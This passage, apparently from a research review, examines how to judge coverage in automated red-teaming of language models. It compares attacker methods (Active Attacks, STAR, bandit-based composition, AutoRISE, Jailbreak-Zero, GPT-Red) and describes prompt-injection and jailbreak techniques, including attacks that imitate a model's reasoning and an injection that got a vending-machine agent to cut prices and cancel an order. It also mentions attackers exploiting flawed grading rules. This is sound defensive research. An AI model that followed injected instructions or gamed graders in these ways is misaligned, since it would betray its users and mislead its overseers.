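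In *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply it to the decision to release software. Each report from a test user is one observation, and the share of defects seen once estimates the chance that the next user meets an undiscovered defect. They call this share an upper bound, but the bound holds only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate fell below the true value in 47% of runs.

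A developer might also check the estimate repeatedly and release the product as soon as it falls below the limit. With enough checks, this is likely to happen by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that remains valid however often the developer checks.

Their method works like a bet against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least 1%. In a simple version, the stake starts at 1. An output with no new kind of failure multiplies it by 1.01, and an output with one multiplies it by 0.01. If the claim were true, the stake wouldn't grow on average, and it would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. About 300 outputs in a row without a new kind of failure raise the stake to 20, which lets the developer reject the claim with 95% confidence. The full method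 averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so that failures early in testing don't cancel the later evidence.

### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the estimate

All of these guarantees require a known sampling process, usually independent draws from one fixed distribution. An adaptive attacker chooses each message based on earlier results, so its attempts are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution.

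Suppose the attacker with 200 successes and 30 one-off strategies then succeeds 1,000 more times by repeating one reliable strategy. The Good-Turing estimate falls from 15% to 30/1,200, or 2.5%, although the repeats provide no information about untried strategies. The estimate can also be too high. If the attacker never repeats a successful strategy, each one appears only once in its record, and the estimate stays at 100% even when only a few strategies remain untried.

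AutoPI's results show that a search can stop finding new successful techniques before it has found all those that work. When AutoPI only rewrote the seed, it succeeded with 20 techniques in the first 100 attempts per scenario and with no new ones in the next 429. A tester who saw only this search might conclude that it had found nearly everything. On the same target, the taxonomy sweep had succeeded with 24 techniques by the 100th attempt and 31 by the 529th.

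Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make a related point about fuzzers, programs that test software with large numbers of generated inputs. In fuzzing, a common bug is one the generator hits often, whereas for a release decision it is one that many users meet. The same fraction therefore estimates different things depending on whether the observations come from a generator or from users.

The difference matters especially for defects that a user can reach only through another defect. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that these add little risk, because no more users can reach the hidden defect than reach the one in front of it. A similar argument applies to ordinary users in the toy model. If only 1% of them begin with the related question, at most 1% can receive a violation from "engaged". But an attacker who knows the route takes it every time, so this limit gives no protection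 against attackers.

Li, Hays and colleagues extend their method to tests whose distribution differs from that of real use, but the developer has to know how the two differ. Developers can learn this from past requests for ordinary tasks. Nobody knows the distribution of future attacks, and attackers will change their methods in response to new defences.

A tester can still satisfy the sampling assumption for a single attacker by fixing its policy, drawing goals at random and starting each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. The attacker can adapt within a conversation, because each whole conversation counts as one independent draw. The Good-Turing estimate is then valid for the chance that this attacker's next success will be of a new kind, but a different attacker may have a much higher chance of finding something new.

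## Why attackers trained for success explore narrowly

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning often settles on a few kinds of attack and repeats them. Researchers call this mode collapse, and it follows from the usual training objective. If the attacker uses attack kind k with probability π(k), and that kind succeeds with probability p(k), then training maximises

J = Σ π(k) × p(k).

Suppose one kind of attack succeeds 30% of the time and another succeeds 20% of the time, and the attacker gets one attempt per goal. Using each kind half the time gives it a success rate of 25%, while using only the first gives it 30%, the highest it can reach. The attacker with the highest success rate therefore never tests the second kind.

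Training moves toward that result gradually. In the simplest training method, each update shifts the odds in favour of the first kind by an amount proportional to π(1) × π(2) × (0.30 − 0.20). That amount is positive as long as the attacker uses both kinds, so the drift stops only when the second has almost disappeared. A gap of one percentage point would slow the drift but not prevent it.

The argument assumes that each attempt is rewarded separately and that the first kind is better for every goal. Suppose instead that the first kind works on 30 goals out of 100 and the second on a different 20. An attacker that tries each kind once reaches 50 goals, while one that tries the first kind twice reaches only 30. Rewarding the attacker for the better of two attempts would therefore keep both kinds in use. An attacker that learned which kind suits each goal might also keep both.

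Many attackers also pay a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model they started from. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the best policy under this penalty as

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) × exp(R(x) / β),

where x is a prompt, R(x) its expected reward, π_ref the reference model and β the weight of the penalty. If the reference model uses the two kinds equally, β = 0.1 gives a mix of 73% and 27%, while β = 0.02 gives the first kind more than 99% of the attempts. The penalty can't supply a kind of attack that the reference model rarely uses. If the second kind starts at 1%, it ends at about 0.4% even with β = 0.1.

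Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are trained to sample from this whole distribution instead of finding its peak. Yun and colleagues report that GFlowNet attackers still concentrate on the attacks easiest to find and rarely reach the harder ones. Training against a single target probably makes this worse, as it did for GPT-Red, an attacker described in the next section.

### An archive with a place for each kind

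One remedy is to stop different kinds of attack from competing with each other. Rainbow Teaming, from 2024, did this with what Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, describe as a quality-diversity search using MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites is a general search algorithm that keeps an archive divided into cells, for example one per category of attack. It repeats four steps:

1. It picks an attack from the archive and makes a changed copy.
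2. It works out which cell the copy belongs in.
3. It scores the copy.
4. It stores the copy if the cell is empty or the copy beats the attack already there.

In the example with two kinds of attack, the archive keeps both because the 20% attack does not compete with the 30% one. The natural measure of diversity is the share of cells filled.

The designer has to choose the cells, though, and attacks within each cell still compete on score. If attacks that exploit two different weaknesses fall into the same cell, the archive keeps only the one with the higher score.

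### Retraining the target so that old attacks stop working

Yun and colleagues leave the attacker's objective alone and change the target instead. Their procedure runs in rounds:

1. The attacker trains against the target, and the program saves every prompt that succeeds.
2. The target writes refusals to the saved prompts and trains on them.
3. The attacker goes back to its starting weights and forgets its earlier attempts.
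4. The next round begins with the retrained target.

If retraining cut the success rate of the first kind of attack from 30% to 5%, the same objective would then favour the second kind. The default is five rounds, and the diversity of the prompts stopped rising after that. The retraining added 1 hour and 18 minutes to about 22.5 hours of attacker training.

The tests used an attacker with 1.5 billion parameters and four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion. Against the original targets, prompts from this method succeeded 88.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.6% for prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet attacker. A tester who chose by attack success rate (ASR) would pick the GFlowNet attacker.

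The ranking changes when each attacker is tested on a target trained to refuse the other's prompts. On the Qwen target, the new method's prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on the GFlowNet prompts, while the GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained on the new method's prompts. The abstract of *Active Attacks* presents this as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, or more than 400-fold, but the two numbers describe different attackers on different targets. The ratio is so large mainly because 0.07% is close to zero. The 31.28% also varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of about 26 points.

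The two figures average 28.1% and 0.2% over the four targets. That is still good evidence that the new method found attacks the GFlowNet attacker missed, and that the GFlowNet attacker found little the new method missed.

Yun and colleagues also propose a measure called categorical distance, which is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories of harm. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, sorts each prompt into one of 11 categories. The new method found attacks in 6 of them, while the published examples from each of the three older reinforcement learning methods all fall into a single category.

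Some of this extra breadth may come from the classifier's mistakes, because each new type of false alarm can look like a new category. For example, one of the published successes is an ordinary question about treating tetanus, which the classifier put under "specialized advice".

### Recombining strategies inside a model

Other systems begin with a list of known attacks and look for new combinations. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, do this in the activations of an open model, Qwen3 4B. (Their system has nothing to do with the STAR test framework for multi-turn conversations.) It works as follows:

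1. A language model writes 100 seed strategies and 100 paraphrases of each.
2. For each strategy, the program learns a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the open model likely to write that strategy when the program adds it to the model's activations.
3. Principal component analysis finds the main directions c₁, c₂ and so on in which the 100 vectors differ, and the variance λᵢ along each.
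4. The program builds a new vector v = μ + Σ wᵢcᵢ, where μ is the average of the 100 vectors and each wᵢ is a random number with mean 0 and variance λᵢ.
5. The open model writes a new strategy with v added to its activations.

A separate model, trained for success, then turns a strategy and a harmful request into a prompt. Training for success can't shorten the list of strategies because they are chosen without any reward, but the model could still learn to turn different strategies into similar prompts.

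Liu and colleagues needed 98 components to keep 99% of the variance among 100 vectors, so the seeds evidently have little structure in common. This conflicts with their description of the components as basic ingredients of strategies, a small number of which can represent the whole space. Step 4 is closer to mixing all the seeds at random than to combining a few ingredients.

The average distance in meaning between 500 of STAR's strategies was 0.513, compared with 0.315 for AutoDAN-Turbo, which collects strategies as it attacks. With each method's five most effective attacks, the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B was 77% for STAR and 45% for AutoDAN-Turbo. When Liu and colleagues chose prompts at random instead, the rates were 23% and 14%.

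Using 20 seeds instead of 100 removed most of the variety, lowering the average distance from 0.497 to 0.178. The attack success rate (ASR) on Llama 2 7B fell only from 77% to 76%.

Another test started with a varied list of strategies and improved them with a search that mutates the prompts and keeps the successful ones. Selecting for success in this way raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 83% to 87% but lowered all eight of the paper's diversity measures. For instance, the number of clusters per strategy fell from 0.67 to 0.43.

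### Choosing among documented goals and tactics

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, start from a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. That makes about 672 million pairs of one request and one tactic. WildTeaming picks combinations at random. Zymet and colleagues pick them with a contextual bandit, a learning program that repeatedly chooses one option and sees the reward only for that option. Each trial has four steps:

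1. The program draws 500 pairs at random.
2. For each pair, a small neural network estimates the chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is. The program then draws a score from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.
3. An attacker model writes a prompt from the pair with the highest score, and a judge evaluates the target's reply.
4. The network learns from the result, and the program removes the pair from later trials if it succeeded.

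A pair with a mediocre estimate can still be chosen in step 2 if the estimate is very uncertain, which is how the bandit explores. Zymet and colleagues tested one setting with wide uncertainty, which explores more, and one with narrow uncertainty, which exploits what it has learned. The table shows the results of 10,000 trials against Mistral 7B. Higher similarity means the successful attacks are more alike.

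| | Random pairs | Exploring bandit | Exploiting bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Different requests among successes | 2,408 | 3,021 | 2,613 |
| Different tactics among successes | 2,293 | 2,904 | 4,068 |
| Average similarity of successful attacks | 0.271 | 0.270 | 0.336 |

The exploring bandit improves on random choice without making the attacks more alike. The exploiting bandit has about 2,000 more successes than the exploring one but reaches about 400 fewer requests. But it uses far more tactics, so it is narrower by requests but not by tactics. On Llama 3 70B, the exploiting bandit's attack success rate was 45.0%, against 15.5% for the exploring bandit, and its attacks were again more alike.

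Neither setting rewards variety. A bandit explores to learn what works, and it explores less as its estimates become more certain. If it had two kinds of attack that it could repeat freely, it would try both and then almost always use the one that worked more often. In this system, the random shortlist and the ban on repeating successful pairs keep the choices broader.

On HarmBench, a version of the exploiting bandit succeeded on 93.4% of goals against Llama 3 70B, with up to 150 attempts per goal. Zymet and colleagues list 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 24.4% for Rainbow Teaming, both from the paper that introduced AutoDAN-Turbo. These rates measure only how many goals each attacker reached, so they can't show whether Rainbow Teaming's archive contained more kinds of attack.

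### Searching over the attack program

Even a varied list of strategies has to pass through a program that someone wrote in advance. Gautam and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite the program itself. In each cycle, the agent edits the program, which then attacks the targets for five minutes. The agent keeps the edit if this score goes up:

S = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + category coverage + target coverage).

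Diversity is the average distance between prompts. Novelty is the share of prompts that aren't too similar to any from the previous three cycles. A harm category counts as covered after three successes, and a target counts as covered after one success.

These extra terms may be too small to prevent collapse. In the example with two kinds, suppose that prompts of the same kind are 0.2 apart and prompts of different kinds are 0.5 apart. Using only the first kind gives a reward of 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.200 from success and diversity. An even mix has an average distance of 0.35 and gives 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.185, so its total reward would be lower unless the other terms made up the difference. The novelty term may not help much, because new wording for the same attack also counts as novel.

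Gautam and colleagues tested how much the freedom to rewrite the program matters by running three versions for 30 cycles against GPT-4.1. In the last 13 cycles, the ASR averaged 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79% when it could change anything. In the second version, each new template raised novelty for only one or two cycles before its prompts started to resemble earlier ones.

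The agent still ended up with a narrow set of attacks. In a run against four moderately resistant targets, three techniques from the starting program produced 90% of the successes. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, two techniques that the agent found outside the starting program produced 97%. Gautam and colleagues call both techniques inventions, although one is a cipher attack, and researchers had already published attacks of that kind.

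Narrow attacks can still work on other models. The prompts from the second run succeeded 40% to 45% of the time on three models the agent had never attacked, all from other companies.

### The trade-off among coverage, diversity and fidelity

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measure what variety costs. They give the attacker a written policy for each of 14 kinds of harm instead of a list of specific requests, and define three measures besides ASR:

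- Coverage is the share of policies for which more than 10% of the attacker's prompts succeed. Prompts that share too many word pairs with an earlier success don't count.
- Diversity is the average number of topics per policy. A clustering program counts the topics in a sample of up to 1,000 successful prompts.
- Fidelity is the perplexity of real users' prompts divided by the perplexity of the attack prompts. Perplexity is higher when a language model finds a text harder to predict, and the model here is a version of GPT-2 trained on real users' prompts. A fidelity of 0.5 means that the attack prompts have twice the perplexity of real ones.

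Hu and colleagues had a model write thousands of prompts per policy, then trained it to prefer prompts that had worked over prompts that had failed. They could favour diversity by removing near-duplicates from the successful prompts, and fidelity by adding training pairs in which the more naturally worded prompt is preferred. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, and a prompt counted as a success only if the judge flagged all five replies to it.

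| Attacker | Policies covered | Average ASR | Topics per policy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained without near-duplicates | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained for success and natural wording | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained with both changes | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

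Training for success more than doubled the attack success rate and slightly reduced the number of topics. It probably narrowed the topics more than this count shows, because the untrained attacker may have had fewer than 1,000 successes to sample from on the hardest policies, which would lower its topic count. Coverage also rose, since a single trick that works often enough can cover a policy.

On this target, removing near-duplicates almost doubled the number of topics and lowered ASR by less than four points. The version with both changes beats the untrained attacker on every measure, but none of the four trained versions beats another on all of them. The four form a Pareto frontier, where improving one measure means giving up some of another. The frontier includes only the versions that Hu and colleagues tried, so a different method could still do better on every measure.

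They also repeated the attack after two rounds of safety training on the target, retraining the attacker each time. The attacker's ASR fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, and the number of topics fell from 321 to 306. This is a reason for caution about *Active Attacks*, where the retrained targets refused 99.7% of the test prompts on average. Those prompts came from attackers that had already finished training, so the result doesn't show how a new attacker would do against the same targets.

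### When different texts exploit the same weakness

Most of these diversity scores compare texts, but a tester wants to know how many weaknesses an attacker has found. A program usually turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance between embeddings. That distance depends on wording and subject matter as well as the method of attack.

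Suppose attacker A has found one weakness and words its attack in many ways, so its prompts are 0.45 apart on average. Attacker B has found two weaknesses but writes in a uniform style, so its prompts are 0.1 apart when they use the same weakness and 0.5 apart when they use different ones. If B uses each weakness half the time, its average distance is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. A has the higher average distance, although B has found more weaknesses.

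Yun and colleagues found that two of the older attackers had fairly high distances between prompts, even though the prompts were concentrated in a few categories of harm. Strange wording can also raise the distance. Some of STAR's published strategies contain phrases that barely make sense, including one about "lithifying" an instruction, and random changes to a model's activations could easily produce more.

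Sorting attacks by harm category avoids the problem of wording, but it measures what the attacker asks for instead of how it gets an answer. In the AutoRISE run where three techniques produced 90% of the successes, the attacks covered all eight harm categories. A developer who saw only the category count would think the test was broad, even though blocking those three techniques might have stopped most of the successful attacks.

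The choice of diversity measure can also change how attackers rank. Liu and colleagues compared the prompts of five attackers, and STAR's had the largest average distance. But STAR came fourth on the Simpson index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts fall into different clusters. They suggest that STAR's prompt writer has a recognisable style, which makes its prompts cluster unevenly.

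Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Zymet and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.271, or a distance of about 0.73, between attacks that WildTeaming built from random pairs, while Liu and colleagues found a distance of 0.40 between STAR's prompts. This doesn't show that random pairs produce more varied attacks than STAR, because STAR's prompts were written for the same request, whereas the WildTeaming attacks were on thousands of different requests and would be far apart even if they all used the same trick. The WildTeaming score also counts only successful attacks, while the scores for STAR's strategies include ones that may never have worked.

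Category counts have the same problem. The papers report 6 of 11 categories for *Active Attacks*, 12 or 13 of 14 for *Jailbreak-Zero* and 8 of 8 for AutoRISE, but each uses its own list and rule for when a category counts as covered. An attacker that succeeds with 5% of its prompts in every category would cover no categories under *Jailbreak-Zero*'s rule, but would cover all of them under AutoRISE's rule after enough attempts.

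Training a target on one attacker's prompts and then testing it with another's comes closer to counting weaknesses than comparing the texts does, because the result depends on how the target responds. In *Active Attacks*, targets trained on prompts from REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, refused almost 100% of further prompts from the same attacker. Tested only with REINFORCE, they would have looked almost perfectly safe, but they refused only 45% of prompts from the attacker that had trained against a changing target.

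This test can also mislead. If the target learns to refuse only particular wordings, a paraphrase of an old attack will look like a new weakness. If it learns to refuse too much, it will also block attacks that exploit different weaknesses, and they will all seem to exploit the same one. Yun and colleagues checked that one retrained model kept its scores on six general tests, but these don't measure how often it refuses harmless questions. Adding paraphrases of the old attacks and a set of harmless questions to the test would help distinguish these cases.

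## What an attack's success or failure shows about a model's safety

A planning attacker's success isn't enough to show that the developer tested only a small part of the attack space. Nor can a tester conclude that a model is safe just because a strong attacker got no violations. Both conclusions also depend on claims about the search, the judge and the target, many of which a tester can check.

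### From a violation to thin coverage

The argument from success has four premises:

1. A planner reached a violation.
2. Real users could reach the same state.
3. The developer's safety training and tests had not covered that state.
4. They had not covered similar states either.

If all four are true, the coverage was thin.

The judge may have flagged a violation by mistake, but a competent reader can rule this out by checking the transcript. One confirmed violation is enough for the argument, and adding 500 unchecked ones doesn't strengthen it.

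A confirmed violation may still be out of reach for real users. AutoPI's attacker, for example, knows both the user's task and the goal of the injection, and it can make hundreds of attempts at each scenario. Damianakis and Psounis note that an outside attacker rarely knows this much, and that every failed attempt risks detection. They don't treat their results as an estimate of real-world risk or as a limit on what other attackers could do.

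Once someone has found an attack, others can use it without repeating the search. Wei and colleagues showed that the last two or three messages of a five-turn attack are often enough to repeat it, and anyone can copy those messages. To check whether real users could reach the same state, a tester can replay the finished attack in a new conversation with the product while its monitor is running. This test doesn't show how many people would try the attack.

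It is harder to establish that the developer hadn't covered the state, because a state that the developer trained on and tested can still fail by chance. Suppose the developer covered 90% of states, which now produce a violation 0.1% of the time, and missed the other 10%, which produce one 20% of the time. If a planner sends one message from a randomly chosen state and gets a violation, the chance that the developer missed that state is

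0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 96%.

If the planner can send up to 1,000 messages from the same state, even a covered state yields at least one violation 63% of the time, and a missed one almost always does. The chance that the developer missed the state, after a violation, is then only 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.63), or 15%. So a violation at the end of a long search is much weaker evidence of a gap than one on the first try.

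Replaying the attack also helps distinguish covered states from missed ones. In 20 new attempts, a covered state would produce no violations 98% of the time, compared with 1% for a missed state. The run that found the attack shouldn't count, since the search selected it because it worked. A high violation rate on replay still doesn't prove that the state was missing from the training data, because the developer may have trained on it without much effect. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened.

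Generalizing to similar states is the weakest part of the argument, because a hundred violations may all come from one weakness. To test this step, a tester has to decide in advance what counts as similar. They might keep the attacker's tactic and change the request, or keep the request and change the opening messages. If 40 of 100 such variants succeed, the model's failure rate on that group is probably between 30% and 50%. That is good evidence of a gap around the original attack, but the estimate doesn't apply to the rest of the space, and one fix might close the whole gap.

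Success rates are a poor guide to the number of weaknesses. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system, which counts each combination of attack method, environment and consequence as a separate vulnerability. Three defences removed between 7.3% and 18.8% of the vulnerabilities, but the defence that lowered the attack success rate (ASR) most did not remove the most vulnerabilities. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

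### From a failed search to a safe model

The argument from failure is shorter: a strong planner found nothing, so the model is safe. It needs at least these claims:

- The planner's actions include the ones that a successful attack would require.
- The planner would probably have found such an attack within its budget.
- The judge would have recognised the violation.
- The model that users get is at least as resistant as the one in the test.
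- Real attackers don't have better methods.

The claim about the budget is easy to put in numbers. Write p for the probability, before the test, that the model has a weakness of the relevant kind, and d for the probability that the search would find it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a weakness is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If the probability p that a model has a weakness is 0.5 before testing, a failed search lowers it to 9% when the search had a d = 0.9 chance of finding an existing weakness, but only to 41% when d = 0.3. A tester can roughly estimate d by running the same attacker on models with known weaknesses.

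Strong attackers do miss things. AutoPI's two main strategies each broke 6 of 97 scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5, but together they broke 7, so each missed at least one that the other found. On Qwen3.6-35B, three techniques never worked for the full taxonomy sweep but did work for a rival attacker. (The sweep stops at its first success in each scenario, so it may simply not have reached them in the right place.)

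Defences that did very well in early tests have also failed against later attackers. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study by Nasr and colleagues of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

An attack can also fail because the model can't do what the attacker wants. To check for this, Damianakis and Psounis gave the model the attacker's tasks as ordinary user requests, up to 50 times each. If the model never completes a task when a user asks for it, a failed injection with that task isn't evidence that the model is resistant to injection. A more capable successor might complete the task and be easier to attack.

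### Prompt injection and GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI built mainly to find prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to produce forbidden content, whereas a prompt injection gets it to follow an instruction from a source with too little authority. OpenAI ranks system and developer instructions above the user's, and text returned by tools below them all. In a direct injection, a user overrides the developer's instructions, while in an indirect injection, the kind AutoPI uses, a third party hides the instruction in something the model reads during a task.

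In a prompt injection, the hidden instruction can be harmless in itself, such as an order to change a price. A model could therefore resist every jailbreak and still follow hidden instructions, or the reverse. Success is also easier to check for prompt injection, because a program can often detect whether the agent changed the price or sent a file. For jailbreaks, GPT-Red's training uses a rubric that compares the reply with a maximally harmful answer.

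GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker and several defender models train against each other. Each round works roughly like this:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place for the attack, such as one tool response.
2. The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it, for as long as its query budget allows.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules of the scenario, for example by editing text that a real attacker couldn't control.
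4. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing the task. Both then update.

The revision in step 2 is a form of closed-loop planning. In a test with an attacker that had no self-play training, revising attacks in sequence gave a higher attack success rate than making the same number of independent attempts, and the gap grew with the budget. This is fairly direct evidence that feedback helps more than extra attempts alone, although the test used direct injections rather than jailbreaks.

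In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Attackers trained against a fixed defender also did worse against other defenders. Wallace and colleagues therefore added more defenders, including some that were highly resistant to different kinds of attack. When they trained an attacker against nine defenders, the attacks it found for one didn't always work on the other eight, so it had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

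The final version of GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI's main reinforcement learning runs for recent models. It then wrote attacks for training GPT-5.6.

### Testing both arguments on GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's announcement, gives the two best-known results. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human red teamers, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. These are the developer's own measurements, and GPT-Red is an internal system, so outsiders can't repeat them. The two percentages also count different things:

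| Kind of attack | Target | What the percentage counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios | 84% |
| Indirect injection | GPT-5.6 | Attempts | Below 4% |
| Direct injection | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts | 0.05% |
| Direct injection that imitates the model's reasoning | GPT-5.6 | Stored attacks | 4.1% |

A successful attack on GPT-5.1 is fairly good evidence that the model is unsafe. In training, OpenAI's attackers commonly exploited ambiguous rules that made the checking program fail a reasonable reply, so some of their successes weren't real violations. Outcomes such as a changed price are much harder to dispute.

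It is less clear whether real attackers could do the same. After an attempt, GPT-Red often gets a record of the target's whole run and the target's token probabilities, which few outsiders could get. But it also attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, where failed attempts couldn't alert anyone, it got the real agent to cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item for resale at $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. An attacker without a close copy of the system would find such an attack harder.

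GPT-5.1 was trained to follow the ranking of instructions, but not on attacks from a strong automated attacker. One class of attacks, which imitate the model's private reasoning, succeeded against it about 95% of the time. The training evidently left a large gap, and probably more than one. It is hard to say how many, because Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by reading them and don't report a count.

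The comparison with human red teamers is less informative than it looks, because access to the target probably accounts for part of GPT-Red's lead. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red teamers when it wrote a single attack without that access, and much better once it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

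The 0.05% success rate does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol is safe from direct injection, because it is an average over attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The average also hides differences between kinds of attack. In a separate test of attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, GPT-5.6 failed 4.1% of the time, about 80 times as often, although grading errors may explain some of those failures.

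Indirect injection remains a larger problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the success rate of the stronger attacks at about 3.8%, and notes that a sizeable number would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. With 20 independent attempts per scenario, that average could mean that anywhere from 3.8% to 54% of scenarios eventually fail. The low end assumes that a few scenarios always fail and the rest never do, and the high end assumes that all are equally hard. (OpenAI ran this test without the product's other safeguards, so real attackers should do worse.)

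GPT-Red found successful attacks against nearly all the models it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. In another test, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 attacked a coding agent in ten scenarios. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red in the easy scenarios, but in the harder ones it stopped finding attacks while GPT-Red kept finding them. If OpenAI had run only GPT-5.5, it might have concluded that the agent was safe in the harder scenarios.

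That record is a less reliable guide to GPT-5.6, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Suppose a model has ten weaknesses and an attacker can find seven. The developer trains the model on its attacks and fixes all seven. The same attacker now finds nothing, but the three weaknesses it couldn't find remain. GPT-Red is somewhat less limited than this attacker because it can query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but it trained against models up to GPT-5.5.

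Attackers can do much worse against a model they didn't train on, as *MJ* showed with GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-Red trained against many defenders, so its performance may drop less against an unfamiliar one. Still, a version trained against GPT-5.6 would test that model much better than the version that produced the 0.05% result.

If GPT-Red fails to jailbreak a model, that is hardly any evidence that the model is safe from jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, attacks that use images, and content-policy jailbreaks. If it found no multi-turn jailbreak in GPT-5.6, that could easily be because it isn't very good at finding them.

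### Does training on found attacks protect against different ones?

Wallace and colleagues kept some material out of GPT-5.6's training to test whether the model could resist attacks it hadn't trained on. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best. On several of OpenAI's other benchmarks for indirect injection, GPT-5.6 Sol resists over 97% of attacks.

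The protection carried over only partly. The stronger half was designed to be difficult, which may explain some of the gap. But much of the test material came from GPT-Red, so it probably differed from the training attacks more in setting and strength than in technique.

Attacks written by people are a better test of unfamiliar techniques. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the competition's dataset, after one grading mistake was corrected. But there was little room for improvement, because human red teamers had broken the much weaker GPT-5.1 in only 13% of scenarios. The attacks also had not been adapted to GPT-5.6.

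The gains don't seem to extend to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did about as well as their recent predecessors in a test where attackers probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation. It also reports that Sol resisted all the known prompt injections tested in connected apps, but GPT-5.3 Instant had already resisted 99.8% of them.

The jailbreak result is tentative. OpenAI ran the August models at their lowest reasoning setting, whereas the GPT-Red study used a high one. OpenAI also calls the results directional and warns that they vary more at high attack budgets, where both the grader and the model must be robust to the attacks. But the lack of a clear improvement would be expected if training against injection teaches a model which sources to obey and has little effect on what it will tell a user.

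Training a model on a narrow set of attacks may even make it more vulnerable to others. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment by He and colleagues that added attacks from a reinforcement learning system to a model's safety training. The attacks clustered on two templates. After the training, a family of attacks that was not in it succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. The increase is small, but a developer would have expected the rate to fall.

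They also cite an example from Anthropic, which trained early versions of a model to recognise injections in tool results. Those versions became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. The model may have learned to distrust tool results instead of learning to tell data from instructions.

Other evidence collected by Damianakis and Psounis suggests that training on more varied attacks helps. Dabas and colleagues found that models resisted unseen jailbreaks better when a training set of the same size covered more attack skills. In tests with HarmBench, adversarial training protected least against attacks unlike those in the training set. *Active Attacks* reports a similar pattern, in which target models trained on a narrow attacker's prompts were still vulnerable to a more varied attacker.

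A model's resistance to attack also depends on the strength of the attacker it was trained against. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could query the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. On direct injections held back from training, the defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant.

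Training a model on attacks already found generally protects it well against similar attacks, and to some extent against attacks in new settings. Its protection against new techniques is much less certain. To test this, a developer could train the model on all but one class of techniques, then let an attacker adapt to the finished model using only the omitted class.

### What a safety check can see

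A safety check can only catch problems in the material it examines. Li and colleagues distinguish three scopes of observation, and each supports a different claim about coverage.

| Scope | What the check sees | What good test results can support |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | The current message and reply, perhaps with a little context | Coverage of messages that reveal their purpose on their own |
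| One session | The whole conversation | Coverage of attacks that escalate or adapt within a conversation |
| Linked sessions | Several conversations or branches together | Coverage of attacks that spread over conversations, if the service can link them |

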